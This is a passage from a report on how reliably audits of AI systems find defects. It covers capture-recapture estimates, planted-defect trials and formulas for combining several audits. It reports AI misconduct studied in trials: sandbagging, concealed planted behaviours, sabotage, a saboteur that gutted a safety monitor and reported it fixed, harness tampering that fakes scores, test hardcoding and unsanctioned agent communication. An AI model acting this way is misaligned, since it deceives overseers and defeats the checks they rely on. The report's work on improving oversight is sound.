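Frequency works best for auditors who replay ordinary jobs. Suppose the first firm replays 3,000 invoice jobs, with the same chances of recognising and reporting a double payment as before. For a fault that appears in a fraction q of jobs,

p = 0.7 × 0.9 × [1 − (1 − q)^3000]

The firm finds about 16% of faults that appear once in 10,000 jobs and 60% of those that appear once in 1,000. For more common faults, the share levels off at 63%, so the firm doesn't reach 90% at any frequency. The standard curve always rises to 100%, so fitting it would produce a false a90, the frequency at which the firm finds 90% of faults. The handbook allows for curves with a lower maximum in such cases.

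A designer could fit a separate curve for each type of defect, using the defect's frequency as its size. By the handbook's standard, that would take at least 60 planted defects per type. Pooling types to save effort can produce a curve that is wrong for all of them. The handbook gives an example of four engine disks whose average curve did not represent any of the disks.

### Comparing two audits of the same system

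In *capture-recapture*, biologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later counting how many animals in a second catch have marks. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers introduced the method to software inspection in 1992. Each inspector's list of defects acts as one catch, and a defect on two lists counts as recaptured.

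Suppose two firms audit the same version of the invoice agent without consulting each other. One finds 12 defects and the other finds 10, with 6 defects on both lists. The second firm found 6 of the first firm's 12, which suggests that it finds about half of all defects. If so, its 10 findings are half of a total of 20. In general,

estimated total = (defects found by A × defects found by B) / defects found by both

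Together, the firms found 16 different defects (12 + 10 − 6), which leaves 4 of the estimated 20 unfound. The first firm would have missed 8 of the 20, or 40%, and the second firm 10, or 50%.

With so few defects, a small change in the overlap has a large effect on the estimate. If the firms had 5 defects in common instead of 6, the estimate would be 24 defects in total, with 7 unfound. If they had 7 in common, it would be about 17 in total, with 2 unfound. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer to report such estimates as a range instead of a single figure.

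Someone also has to decide which findings match. One firm may report that the agent loses its notes and the other that it pays twice, when the same defect causes both. Failing to match them makes the overlap too small and the estimated total too high. False alarms also raise the estimated total, since the firms are unlikely to make the same false claim.

In a staged audit, the company normally fixes the defects the first firm found before the second firm arrives, so the second firm cannot find them again. The overlap between the two firms' findings falls towards zero, and the capture-recapture formula then gives a huge estimate of total defects or no estimate at all. To use the method, the designer has to keep an unrepaired copy of the system for the second firm to audit.

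Even if both firms audit the same version and their findings are matched perfectly, the estimate will be too low if they tend to miss the same defects. Suppose the agent has 30 defects. For each of 20 defects, the first firm has a 0.6 probability of finding it and the second has a 0.5 probability, independently of the first. The other 10 appear only in idle jobs, which neither firm tests. On average, the firms will find 12 and 10 defects, with 6 in common, as before. The formula again gives a total of 20 defects, with 4 unfound, but 14 are actually unfound, and the firms' true miss rates are 60% and 67%.

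The estimate can be too low even if both firms have some chance of finding every defect. Suppose there are 10 easy defects that each firm finds with probability 0.9 and 10 hard ones that each finds with probability 0.2. On average, each firm finds 11 defects, and 8.5 of those are found by both. These averages give an estimate of about 14 defects in all, with less than one unfound, but the firms actually miss an average of 6.5 of the 20.

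This happens because the defects that one firm finds are mostly easy ones, so the other firm's success with them overstates its success in general. When there are many defects, the estimate is close to

true total × (mean of p₁ × mean of p₂) / mean of (p₁ × p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two firms' detection probabilities for each defect. If the same defects tend to be hard for both firms, the denominator is larger than the numerator and the estimate is too low. If the firms specialise in different kinds of defect, the error goes the other way. An auditor who reads code and one who tests outputs may have few findings in common, even if together they find nearly everything.

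Early evidence for the method was weak. When Eick and colleagues first applied it to software design inspections, they did not know the true number of defects. They asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors said yes. But if all the inspectors had overlooked a type of defect, they would have had no reason to think an estimate was too low.

Briand and colleagues had a better test because they knew the true number of defects in each document. They used records of software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center inspecting eight versions of requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. They formed every possible team of a given size from the inspectors and compared each estimate with the true number. The estimates were usually too low. None of the formulas was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. With three, one of the better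 formulas typically gave an estimate 27% too low. Formulas with smaller typical errors sometimes gave estimates that were far too high.

Briand and colleagues recommend using at least four inspectors and the jackknife estimator, a formula that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. It uses the number of defects that only one inspector found, the number that two found, and so on. Many defects that only one inspector found suggest that others remain. The estimator corrects for part of the difference in difficulty, but no such formula can count defects that every inspector is certain to miss.

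Other researchers have tried to correct the error using past experience. In Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam's *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, inspectors looked for language errors in a text. The basic estimate was too low. Briand and colleagues recount that separating errors found by many inspectors from those found by few improved the estimate but left it too low, while a stricter separation made it too high. An AI audit regime would need its own records to choose between such corrections.

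With only two inspectors, the method may still help with the simpler decision of whether to inspect again. In simulations, el Emam and Laitenberger found that a formula allowing the two inspectors to differ in skill led to better decisions than never reinspecting. A regulator could similarly use a high estimate as a reason to order another audit, but should not treat a low one as proof that few defects remain.

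### Defects that come to light later

A company can also score an audit in hindsight. It records each defect that users, monitoring or later audits reveal, then checks the version history to see whether the defect was already present during the audit. Cancer screening programmes similarly count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings.

Suppose an audit of the invoice agent finds 12 defects, and over the next year 6 more surface that were present during the audit. The audit missed at least 6 of 18 defects, or a third. If 4 more are still hidden, it missed 10 of 22, or 45%. The miss rate calculated from known defects is therefore a minimum, and it rises as more old defects surface.

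Companies' own incident reports are usually the best source for dates, but how long a defect went undiscovered depends on what counts as discovery. In the case of the OpenAI agents' unsanctioned message boards, some staff noticed unauthorised communication in less than a month, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the boards until more than a month had passed. The longer delay is the fairer comparison with an audit, because an audit's findings must also reach someone who can act on them.

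The start date can be just as uncertain. Anthropic's compiler bug stayed hidden for about eight months counting from the workaround that masked it, but for much less time counting from when it began to affect outputs. A designer who wants to count such a bug as a miss should decide beforehand whether audits are supposed to find dormant faults.

Averaging the delays in these few well-known cases would not give a miss rate. Calculating a miss rate requires the total number of defects present, including those still hidden, but a list of incidents contains only the defects that surfaced. It also requires identifying a particular audit that could have found each defect.

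A list of faults made too soon after release will understate the average delay before faults surface. Suppose a month's releases contain 20 faults, of which 10 surface after one month and 10 after a year. A list made six months after release would include only the first 10, with an average delay of one month, while the true average is six and a half months. Older releases give better estimates because their slow faults have had time to surface, but they may be poor evidence about a company's current systems.

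### Correcting a count for defects not found

If auditors find each defect with a known probability p and they find X defects, X/p estimates the total number. For example, an audit that finds 12 defects with p = 0.6 gives an estimate of 20. Mills's method uses planted faults to estimate p. If testers find 15 of 20 planted faults, the estimate of p is 0.75, and 9 real faults found in the same test give an estimated total of 12 real faults.

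Canale uses this correction in a simple mathematical model of hidden failures, and points out that the result is an estimate, not an upper limit. If there are 20 defects and p is 0.6, the auditors will find between 10 and 14 about three quarters of the time, which gives estimates from 17 to 23. The raw count of 12 is a minimum if none of the findings is a false alarm. If 3 of the 12 are false alarms, the corrected total falls from 20 to 15.

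Auditors estimate p, the share of defects they find, from a trial with planted defects, so p is uncertain. If they found 12 of 20 planted defects, the 95% confidence interval for p is about 0.36 to 0.81. If they then find 12 real defects, the total could be anywhere from about 15 to 33. Without a trial, finding 12 real defects would be consistent with a total of about 13 if p is 0.9, or 120 if p is 0.1.

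The correction also doesn't help when an audit finds nothing. It then gives an estimate of zero defects for any p, yet an audit with p = 0.1 has a 35% chance of finding none of 10 defects. Interpreting a clean report instead requires Bayes' rule or an upper limit on the number of defects.

The correction also fails if p is zero for some defects. Suppose an agent has 20 defects, and the auditors have a 0.8 chance of finding each of 15 but no chance of finding the other 5, which appear only in idle jobs. On average they find 12. If their trial planted only defects they can find, it gives p = 0.8, and the correction estimates a total of 12 / 0.8 = 15 defects instead of 20. Repeating the audit or enlarging the trial would not change that estimate.

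Adding idle-job faults to the trial would show that the auditors miss all of them. The designer would then know about the gap, but could not correct for it, because X and p would both be zero for that type. To estimate how many idle-job faults there are, the auditors would first have to leave jobs idle.

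## Detection rates measured in trials of AI audits

Several research groups have planted defects in AI systems to test whether auditors would find them. The auditors found some defects more than 90% of the time and others less than 10% of the time. Some trials didn't include defect-free systems, so there is less evidence about false alarms than about missed defects.

### Hidden behaviours in AuditBench

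In the largest trial of whole audits, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 14 unwanted behaviours into copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, need a particular context. The researchers made four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model not to admit it, for a total of 56.

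The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then submitted up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another AI model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers compared 13 sets of tools and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set, for a total of 896 runs per set.

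The auditing agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool uses a second AI model to write up to 100 openings of memos, logs and other documents, which the audited model continues as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. When the agent had to write each opening itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

The rates behind these averages differ widely between behaviours. With chat access, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare, which made models withhold information from users who might harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs. It found a tendency to defer to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. When the agent could also read summaries of Petri audits, it found the deference in 41 runs but the concern for animals in only 37, and its overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

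A tool can also greatly increase how often an agent finds a defect. One model criticised AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat access and in 15 of 16 with the best tool.

Detection also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Half the models learned it from invented documents describing it, and half from example conversations. On the models that learned from documents, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs when the training against confession was weaker and 82.6% when it was stronger. Its overall rate was 58.0% and the four groups are equal in size, so it averaged only about 31% on models that learned from conversations. In the hardest group, which combined conversations with the stronger training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than plain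 chat.

Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately but did not help the agent, partly because it often left them unused. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain text-continuation tool, the agent never called it. Other tools distracted it from useful work. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. A technique meant to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

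The agent also had trouble turning evidence into the right guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool that examines the model's internal activity pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

### False alarms that AuditBench did not measure

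Sheshadri and colleagues told the agent that the model had a planted behaviour and urged it to keep looking. All 56 models did have one, so no run tested what the agent would report about a model without a planted behaviour. The agent could also succeed when nine of its ten guesses were wrong, while a client who received those guesses as findings would have to check them all. The rates of 35.5% and 58.0% therefore measure how often the agent could name a defect it had been told was there. An auditor who must first decide whether there is anything to report would probably find fewer defects.

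An AI auditor may also raise many false alarms. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 read samples of a model's answers and either described a hidden behaviour or concluded that there was none. For an ordinary Llama model with nothing planted in it, the auditor correctly concluded that there was none only 49% of the time under one set of instructions and 53% under another. The main source of confusion was a vague, harmless-sounding goal that could fit most models.

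Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour, and an auditor detects 58% of these but also wrongly flags half of the sound models. The auditor flags 116 models with a hidden behaviour and 400 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms are right. A clean report lowers the chance of a hidden behaviour only from 20% to about 17%. The detection and false-alarm rates come from different trials, and a stronger auditor might improve on both, but a designer who knew only the 58% detection rate would trust this auditor far too much.

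*Telling FIBS* (2026) tested three lie detectors on eight models that deny having a hidden goal. With false alarms held to 2% of honest answers, the detectors caught a median of 39% to 43% of the lies.

These rates apply to single answers, but an audit collects many. If errors are independent, 300 honest answers will almost certainly produce at least one false alarm, and a detector that catches 40% of lies has a 99% chance of catching at least one of ten lies. The audit plan therefore has to state how many flagged answers count as a finding before a designer can convert these rates into a value of p.

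### The UK game with models that hide their abilities

A model that deliberately does badly on tests is *sandbagging*, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to see whether auditors could detect sandbagging.

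A red team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had trained any of the models. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when the red team unlocked its full ability. Benign models could have harmless oddities, such as switching languages while reasoning, which tested whether the blue team would raise false alarms.

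In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but not train them. It classified one of the five models correctly. It caught a sandbagger called Oak, flagged all three benign models, and missed a second sandbagger, Cedar, which it described in its report as "the only model that should be deployed".

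The team's correct suspicion of Oak was also unreliable. The team gave a 75% chance that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking exercises, which it was, but gave a higher chance, 92%, for a set of reasoning problems on which Oak was not sandbagging.

The second phase added 80 person-hours and allowed the team to train the models on a few correct answers. Cedar's scores rose sharply after training on a single example, so the team identified it as a sandbagger. The team also correctly cleared one benign model, but it dropped its suspicion of Oak, the sandbagger it had found in the first phase. It classified two of the five models correctly in the second phase and found one of the two sandbaggers in each phase.

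The team ran out of time before training every model on every test. Later analysis suggested that more training would probably have caught Oak and cleared another benign model. But the researchers knew the answers by then, and they caution that this result is weak evidence of what a blind team could do.

Taylor and colleagues state that the game cannot yield a quantitative detection rate because it used one blue team and only ten models, five of them from an easier practice round. At 95% confidence, finding one sandbagger out of two is consistent with any detection probability from about 1% to 99%. Three false alarms out of three would put the false-alarm rate above 29% at the same confidence level, but only for models whose makers were trying to cause false alarms.

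In the game, training on one correct answer restored both sandbaggers' full performance on the test in question. It sometimes improved benign models too, so it could not reliably distinguish them from sandbaggers. Developers can still use it on every model to measure abilities accurately, and Taylor and colleagues recommend doing so where practical.

### Anthropic's game with overt saboteurs

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They did not train the models to hide the sabotage from auditors, which should make it easier to catch. They put these three models and two benign versions through a lighter form of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model.

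Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results without knowing which models were which. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models.

The automated audit alone identified only the most blatant saboteur. Petri's notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage by all three, but the software lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into average scores and a summary. Even the benign models sometimes behaved erratically, so the averages for the two less blatant saboteurs did not stand out. Bowman found the evidence by opening the transcripts with the worst scores. In one, the most blatant saboteur had to repair a crashing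 safety monitor, but it deleted the patterns the monitor searched for and reported it fixed.

According to Treutlein and colleagues, the automated audit would have succeeded alone if the benign models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released models. An audit designer can't assume they will, so two hours of reading is worthwhile if it finds two more saboteur models.

Bowman missed some evidence. When researchers later prompted one saboteur to continue a sentence about its next deployment, it wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors into Anthropic's systems.

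By the same reasoning as the 29-trial rule, finding three saboteurs out of three supports a detection probability of at least 37%, with 95% confidence. Raising no false alarms on two benign models shows only that the false-alarm rate is below about 78%. The result also depends on one auditor, who works for Anthropic and helped write the study.

The saboteurs were easier to find because they also sabotaged some coding work that had nothing to do with Anthropic. Two of them did this blatantly in less than 1% of responses on ordinary customers' coding tasks, but the audit still produced clear examples. The trial provides no detection rate for a model whose sabotage always looks like an honest mistake. An auditor might have to detect such sabotage from average performance over many tasks, which Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their automated agents do well.

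### Tampering by agents that improve themselves

Some AI agents improve themselves by rewriting their own harness, the code that runs the model, scores its work and saves the results. Such an agent can appear to improve by altering the scoring. In one example, two edited lines replace the agent's measured accuracy with 100% before the harness saves the result. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) measured how well AI auditors find such edits.

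One audit task used real code changes from three self-improving systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote tampered edits to insert into them. For each tampered edit, it also wrote a harmless one for the same place with the same apparent purpose. The auditors received the whole change and the original files, and had to name the tampered lines. The test set had 1,801 samples.

| Auditor | Tampered edits found | Harmless edits wrongly flagged | Cost of one test run |
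|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.7% | 7.4% | $69 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

The small Qwen model found nearly as many tampered edits as the best auditors, but it flagged harmless edits almost as often as tampered ones, so its flags barely help tell the two apart. Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly ever raised a false alarm, but it missed three quarters of the tampering.

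GPT-5.6 Sol audited edits it had written itself, and it may be good at spotting tricks it can think of. Pairing each edit with a harmless twin prevents an auditor from relying on Sol's writing style, but does not remove this advantage. The advantage is probably small, because Claude Opus 5, from a different company, found nearly as many.

Wang, Zhang and Shao then used Luna to audit published records of five real systems. Luna reported tampering in 18.3% of one system's iterations and 84.6% of another's, with the other three in between. There were no verified labels for these changes, although the researchers checked a sample of Luna's findings by hand. If Luna wrongly flagged 6.3% of all harmless edits, it would make at least one false finding in about 73% of changes containing 20 such edits. Ordinary edits are probably easier to clear than the matched ones in the test, so the actual rate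 of false findings should be lower. Even so, the reported rates can't be taken as the frequency of tampering.

In the two systems with the longest runs, some edits that Luna flagged in the first ten iterations were still in the best agent after 80 to 100 iterations. If Luna's findings are correct, one missed edit can affect every later version.

### Whether planted defects resemble natural ones

All these rates come from deliberately created defects, and auditors might do better or worse on natural ones. The researchers give reasons for both possibilities.

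Planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model, while a naturally arising fault may be more spread out. In their results, the best tool readily got models trained on documents describing a behaviour to reproduce such text, which supports the concern. Taylor and colleagues warn that their sandbagging models may have revealed their abilities more easily than a model that hid them to pursue its own goals.

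In the saboteur game, Petri got some models to state their intentions by writing the opening words of their replies or reading their private reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues accept that these methods might work only because of how they trained the models. But they say the audit probably did not depend on these methods, because Bowman also found acts of sabotage by every saboteur.

Planted defects can also be harder to find than naturally occurring ones. The sandbagging models in the UK game had learned when to underperform, so they did not need to reason about it. A model that has to work out when to sandbag might reveal this in written reasoning that an auditor could read. The planted models may also have had no clear representation of themselves as underperforming, which would weaken methods that involve questioning a model about its behaviour or searching its internal activity for deception.

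*Did you lie?* (2026) gives some support to that last point. Its researchers asked an ordinary Llama model and one with a planted objective 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and trained behaviours. They built similar question sets for other planted models, including those from the sandbagging game and AuditBench. They concluded that models' own answers often led to too many errors for use in real audits. A method that relies on those answers could work on a model that can report its own behaviour but fail on a planted model that cannot.

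Training against confession also makes planted behaviours harder to find than many natural ones. Before that training, Sheshadri and colleagues got models to admit their behaviour in about 51% of responses if the models had learned it from documents, and in about 9% if they had learned it from conversations. Many models with natural defects have had no such training. GPT-4o, for instance, was not trained to hide its sycophancy, so the hardest group in AuditBench may be a poor guide to how hard a fault of that kind is to find.

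A planted defect may also rarely show up in a model's behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against criteria set in advance. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B model, as the criteria required. Counting a behaviour that hardly appears as a miss makes auditors look less capable than they are. The comparison with Qwen suggests that the 13 were the smaller Qwen versions of the AuditBench models. Sheshadri and colleagues' main results use the Llama versions, all 56 of which met the looser standard of showing their behaviour more than the ordinary model did.

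Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which artificial defects real ones will resemble. Averaged over all tools, the agent's success rate ranged from 22.2% in the hardest of four groups of models to 51.3% in the easiest. That range is a better guide to the uncertainty than any single average, but all four groups are artificial, and the rate for natural defects could fall outside it. Wang, Zhang and Shao got closer to real conditions by hiding their edits among genuine ones and basing them on tampering they had found in real runs.

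A trial can also use flaws that nobody planted. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested AI auditors on known mistakes in BIXBench, a benchmark for AI agents. Gemini 3.0 Flash precisely identified 45.8% of the known flaws, and five models together identified 83.3%. When the auditors could also read summaries of what agents had done on the tasks, the figures rose to 66.7% and 87.5%. This trial audited a benchmark, not an AI system. It also has the same weakness as trials that use reinserted bugs, because its list of known flaws leaves out any that nobody has found.

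Some AuditBench models had a defect that was not planted. A mistake in the training data led them to write the user's next message after finishing their own reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this only during a later quality check, in 20.3% of the audit transcripts they sampled. They then corrected the data and repeated the experiments. The scoring credited the agent only for reporting the planted behaviour, so the trial couldn't show how well the agent would find a defect like this one.

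None of these trials scored the same auditors on both planted and natural defects of the same type. Without that comparison, a designer can't tell whether the measured rates are too high or too low, let alone correct them.

### Values of p that a designer can use

The table gives the detection rates that the trials support for each kind of defect. These rates are not corrected for the difference between planted and natural defects.

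| Defect | Audit | Detection rate | False alarms | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that ordinary questions bring out | AI agent with chat access, told that a defect exists | Up to about 0.94 | Not measured | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Behaviour that ordinary questions rarely bring out | The same | About 0.06 to 0.27 | Not measured | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Overt sabotage | Petri and two hours of human review | 3 of 3, so at least 0.37 | 0 of 2 models | Treutlein and colleagues |
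| Hidden abilities | Three or four people, 160 and then 80 person-hours | 1 of 2 in each phase, too few for an estimate | 3 of 3 models, then 2 of 3 | Taylor and colleagues |
| Tampering within a known code change | One of the stronger AI models reading the code | About 0.75 to 0.87 | 6% to 9% of matched harmless edits | Wang, Zhang and Shao |

Before an audit, nobody knows whether ordinary questions will bring out a natural defect, so the designer can't tell which of the first two rows applies. The cautious choice is the lower one, unless the auditor has a tool that has worked on several types of planted model. The 896 runs behind each AuditBench average cover only 14 behaviours, so they give a much less certain estimate for a fifteenth behaviour than one might expect from so many runs.

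Detection rates also depend on the auditor's ability. In the tampering trial, rates for general-purpose models ranged from about 25% to 87% on the same edits. AuditBench used a small model with a limited budget as its auditor, and a stronger one might find more.

For the invoice agent, the trials suggest that p, assumed to be 0.6, depends heavily on what the auditor can access. If the auditor can read the code change that introduced the idle-job fault, the tampering trial is the closest match and p might be as high as 0.87, although an honest mistake may look quite different from a deliberate cheat. If the auditor can only submit invoices and read the decisions, the fault is more like a behaviour that ordinary questions rarely reveal, and p might be as low as 0.06. Assuming a 20% chance of the fault before the audit and no false alarms, a clean report would reduce the chance that the fault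 is present to about 3% with the higher p and 19% with the lower.

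## How to calculate what several audits find together

For n audits with the same detection probability p and statistically independent misses,

escape probability = (1 − p)^n

In AuditBench, the AI agent with ordinary chat access found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. At p = 0.355, six audits leave an escape probability of 0.645^6, or 7.2%, and seven leave 4.6%, so a designer who wants a 95% chance of detection needs seven. With the best tool p was 0.58, and four audits are enough because 0.42^4 is 3.1%. The smallest number of audits that reaches a target chance of detection is

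n = ln(1 − target) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

| Detection probability p | Audits for 80% detection | Audits for 95% | Audits for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.355 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| 0.58 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.87 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The audits can have different detection probabilities. If one audit has p = 0.6 and another has p = 0.3, the chance that both miss the defect is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%. The formula assumes that the defect is present at every audit.

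### False alarms add up too

If each audit has a false-alarm rate f, the chance that at least one of n audits raises a false alarm about a sound system is 1 − (1 − f)^n. At f = 0.1 this is 27% for three audits and 52% for seven.

Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 systems have a defect. Seven audits with p = 0.355 flag 191 of the 200, but they also flag 417 of the 800 systems without the defect, so fewer than a third of the flagged systems have it. A single audit flags 71 systems with the defect and 80 without it. Nearly half of the systems it flags have the defect, but it misses 129 of the 200.

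A regime could act only when at least two of three audits report the same defect. With p = 0.6 and f = 0.1, this rule cuts the chance of a false alarm from 27% to 2.8%, but it also cuts the chance of detection from 94% to 65%. Investigating each alarm is usually better, for instance with the repeat run and matched control in the audit plan for the invoice agent. This takes more labour, but it avoids discarding a real defect that only one auditor noticed.

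### Defects that are hard for every auditor

The formula uses a single p, but some defects are much harder to find than others. With chat access, the AuditBench agent found the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and the deference to users who are wrong in 17 of 64. The average p for these two behaviours is 0.60, which gives an escape probability of 6.3% after three audits. Calculated separately, the escape probability is 0.02% for the animal welfare concern and 39.6% for the deference. The average of these two probabilities is 19.8%, about three times the 6.3% calculated from the average p.

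The first audit finds nearly all the easy defects, so most of those that remain are hard to find. In this example, the second audit finds 32% of the defects that the first missed, and the third finds 27% of those still left. A designer who used the average p would plan four audits to find 95% of such defects, but it would take eight.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied the same problem in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's answer. They let the chance that a programmer's version fails vary from one input to another. Whenever it varies, versions fail together more often than independence would give, even if the teams never had any contact. The result carries over to audits, with auditors in place of program versions and defects in place of inputs:

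chance that two audits both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across defects

For the two AuditBench behaviours, this is 0.159 + 0.113, or about 27%, compared with 16% under independence. Because a variance can't be negative, auditors who all work in the same way can't do better together than independence would predict.

Unequal difficulty also makes voting risky. Eckhardt and Lee asked whether adding versions keeps making a system more reliable or whether there is a best number. When audits decide by majority, the answer depends on the defect. The chance that a majority finds the animal concern rises from 94% with one audit to 99% with three. The chance for the deference falls from 27% with one audit to 17% with three and 12% with five, because most auditors miss it and outvote those who find it.

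### Methods that differ on purpose

A regulator can require auditors to use different methods, so that a defect that is hard for one is easy for another. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions written with deliberately different methods. For audits by methods A and B, the extended model gives

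chance that both miss = average miss rate of A × average miss rate of B + covariance of the two miss rates

The covariance is positive if the same defects tend to be hard for both methods to find. It is negative if defects that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the two audits together then find more defects than they would if they were independent. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* reaches the same conclusion for redundant equipment.

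AuditBench contains a small example. When the agent could read summaries of Petri audits as well as chat, it found the deference more often (41 of 64 runs) and the animal concern less often (37 of 64) than with chat alone. If one audit uses chat alone and the other also uses the summaries, both miss the behaviour 14.5% of the time, averaged over the two behaviours. Multiplying their average miss rates, as if the audits were independent, would give 15.6%. Two chat audits would both miss 27% of the time, and two audits with the summaries 15.4%, so most of the improvement over two chat audits comes from using a method that is better at finding the deference. These are only two of the 14 behaviours, and across all 14 the agent did worse with the summaries than with chat alone.

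A different method can be worth using even if it finds fewer defects on its own. Suppose two similar audits each find 60% of defects but tend to miss the same ones, so 28% are missed by both. If a designer replaces one of them with an audit that finds only 40%, but whose misses are unrelated to those of the remaining audit, the share missed by both falls to 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* applies the theory to fault-finding methods, and describes the benefit of combining them as a "quite subtle interplay" between their separate strengths.

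### Correlation between two audits

A designer often doesn't know the miss rate for each defect, but may have an estimate of how strongly two audits' misses go together. If a and b are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses,

chance that both miss = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

If two audits each have a 40% miss rate, the chance that both miss a defect is 16% at ρ = 0, 28% at ρ = 0.5 and 40% at ρ = 1, where the second audit adds nothing. The two chat audits in the example above have ρ = 0.47. That correlation comes entirely from some behaviours being harder to find than others, since the calculation treated the runs on each behaviour as independent.

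When two audits have different miss rates, the correlation ρ between their misses cannot reach 1. The two audits cannot both miss a defect more often than the better one misses it, so miss rates of 10% and 40% allow a correlation of at most about 0.41. Assuming ρ = 0.5 would give a joint miss rate of 11.3%, which is impossible because it exceeds the better audit's 10%.

A planted-defect trial can measure ρ if both auditors are tested on the same defects. Suppose each auditor misses 24 of 60 defects. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 10 of the same defects. If both actually miss 16, ρ is about 0.44.

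### A cause that makes every audit miss

Correlation describes pairs of audits, so a longer series needs another model. The *common-cause model*, which reliability engineers use to set allowances for safety equipment in industrial plants, assumes that one cause sometimes defeats every check at once. In the case of the invoice agent, all the firms might design their tests from the client's description of the agent, and the description might not mention idle jobs. Let g be the chance that such a cause makes every audit miss, and r the chance that a single audit misses when the cause is absent. For k audits,

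escape probability = g + (1 − g)r^k

The total miss rate of one audit is g + (1 − g)r. If that rate is 30% and g is 0.10, then r is 0.22, and the escape probabilities are as follows.

| Audits | Escape probability if misses are independent | With a common cause, g = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.05% |

More audits of the same kind can never bring the escape probability below 10%. After two such audits, a third with the same 30% miss rate but no exposure to the common cause would lower the escape probability to 4.3%.

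The correlation between two audits is not enough to determine how high this floor is. Ghanem and Al-Bander show this with two models that both have a miss rate of 10% and a pairwise correlation of 0.44. In the first, a common cause makes every reviewer miss the fault. The second has no common cause, but its faults range gradually from easy to very hard to find.

| Reviewers | All miss, with a common cause | All miss, with graded difficulty |
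|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.2% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The models differ only when there are three or more reviewers, so a trial needs at least three auditors to distinguish between them. A trial can also measure the escape probability of a whole series directly. If three audits together find all of 59 planted defects, the designer can claim with 95% confidence that the series finds at least 95% of such defects. To claim 99% with the same confidence, the audits would have to find all of 299 planted defects.

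Some researchers describe a panel of correlated judges by its *effective number*,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

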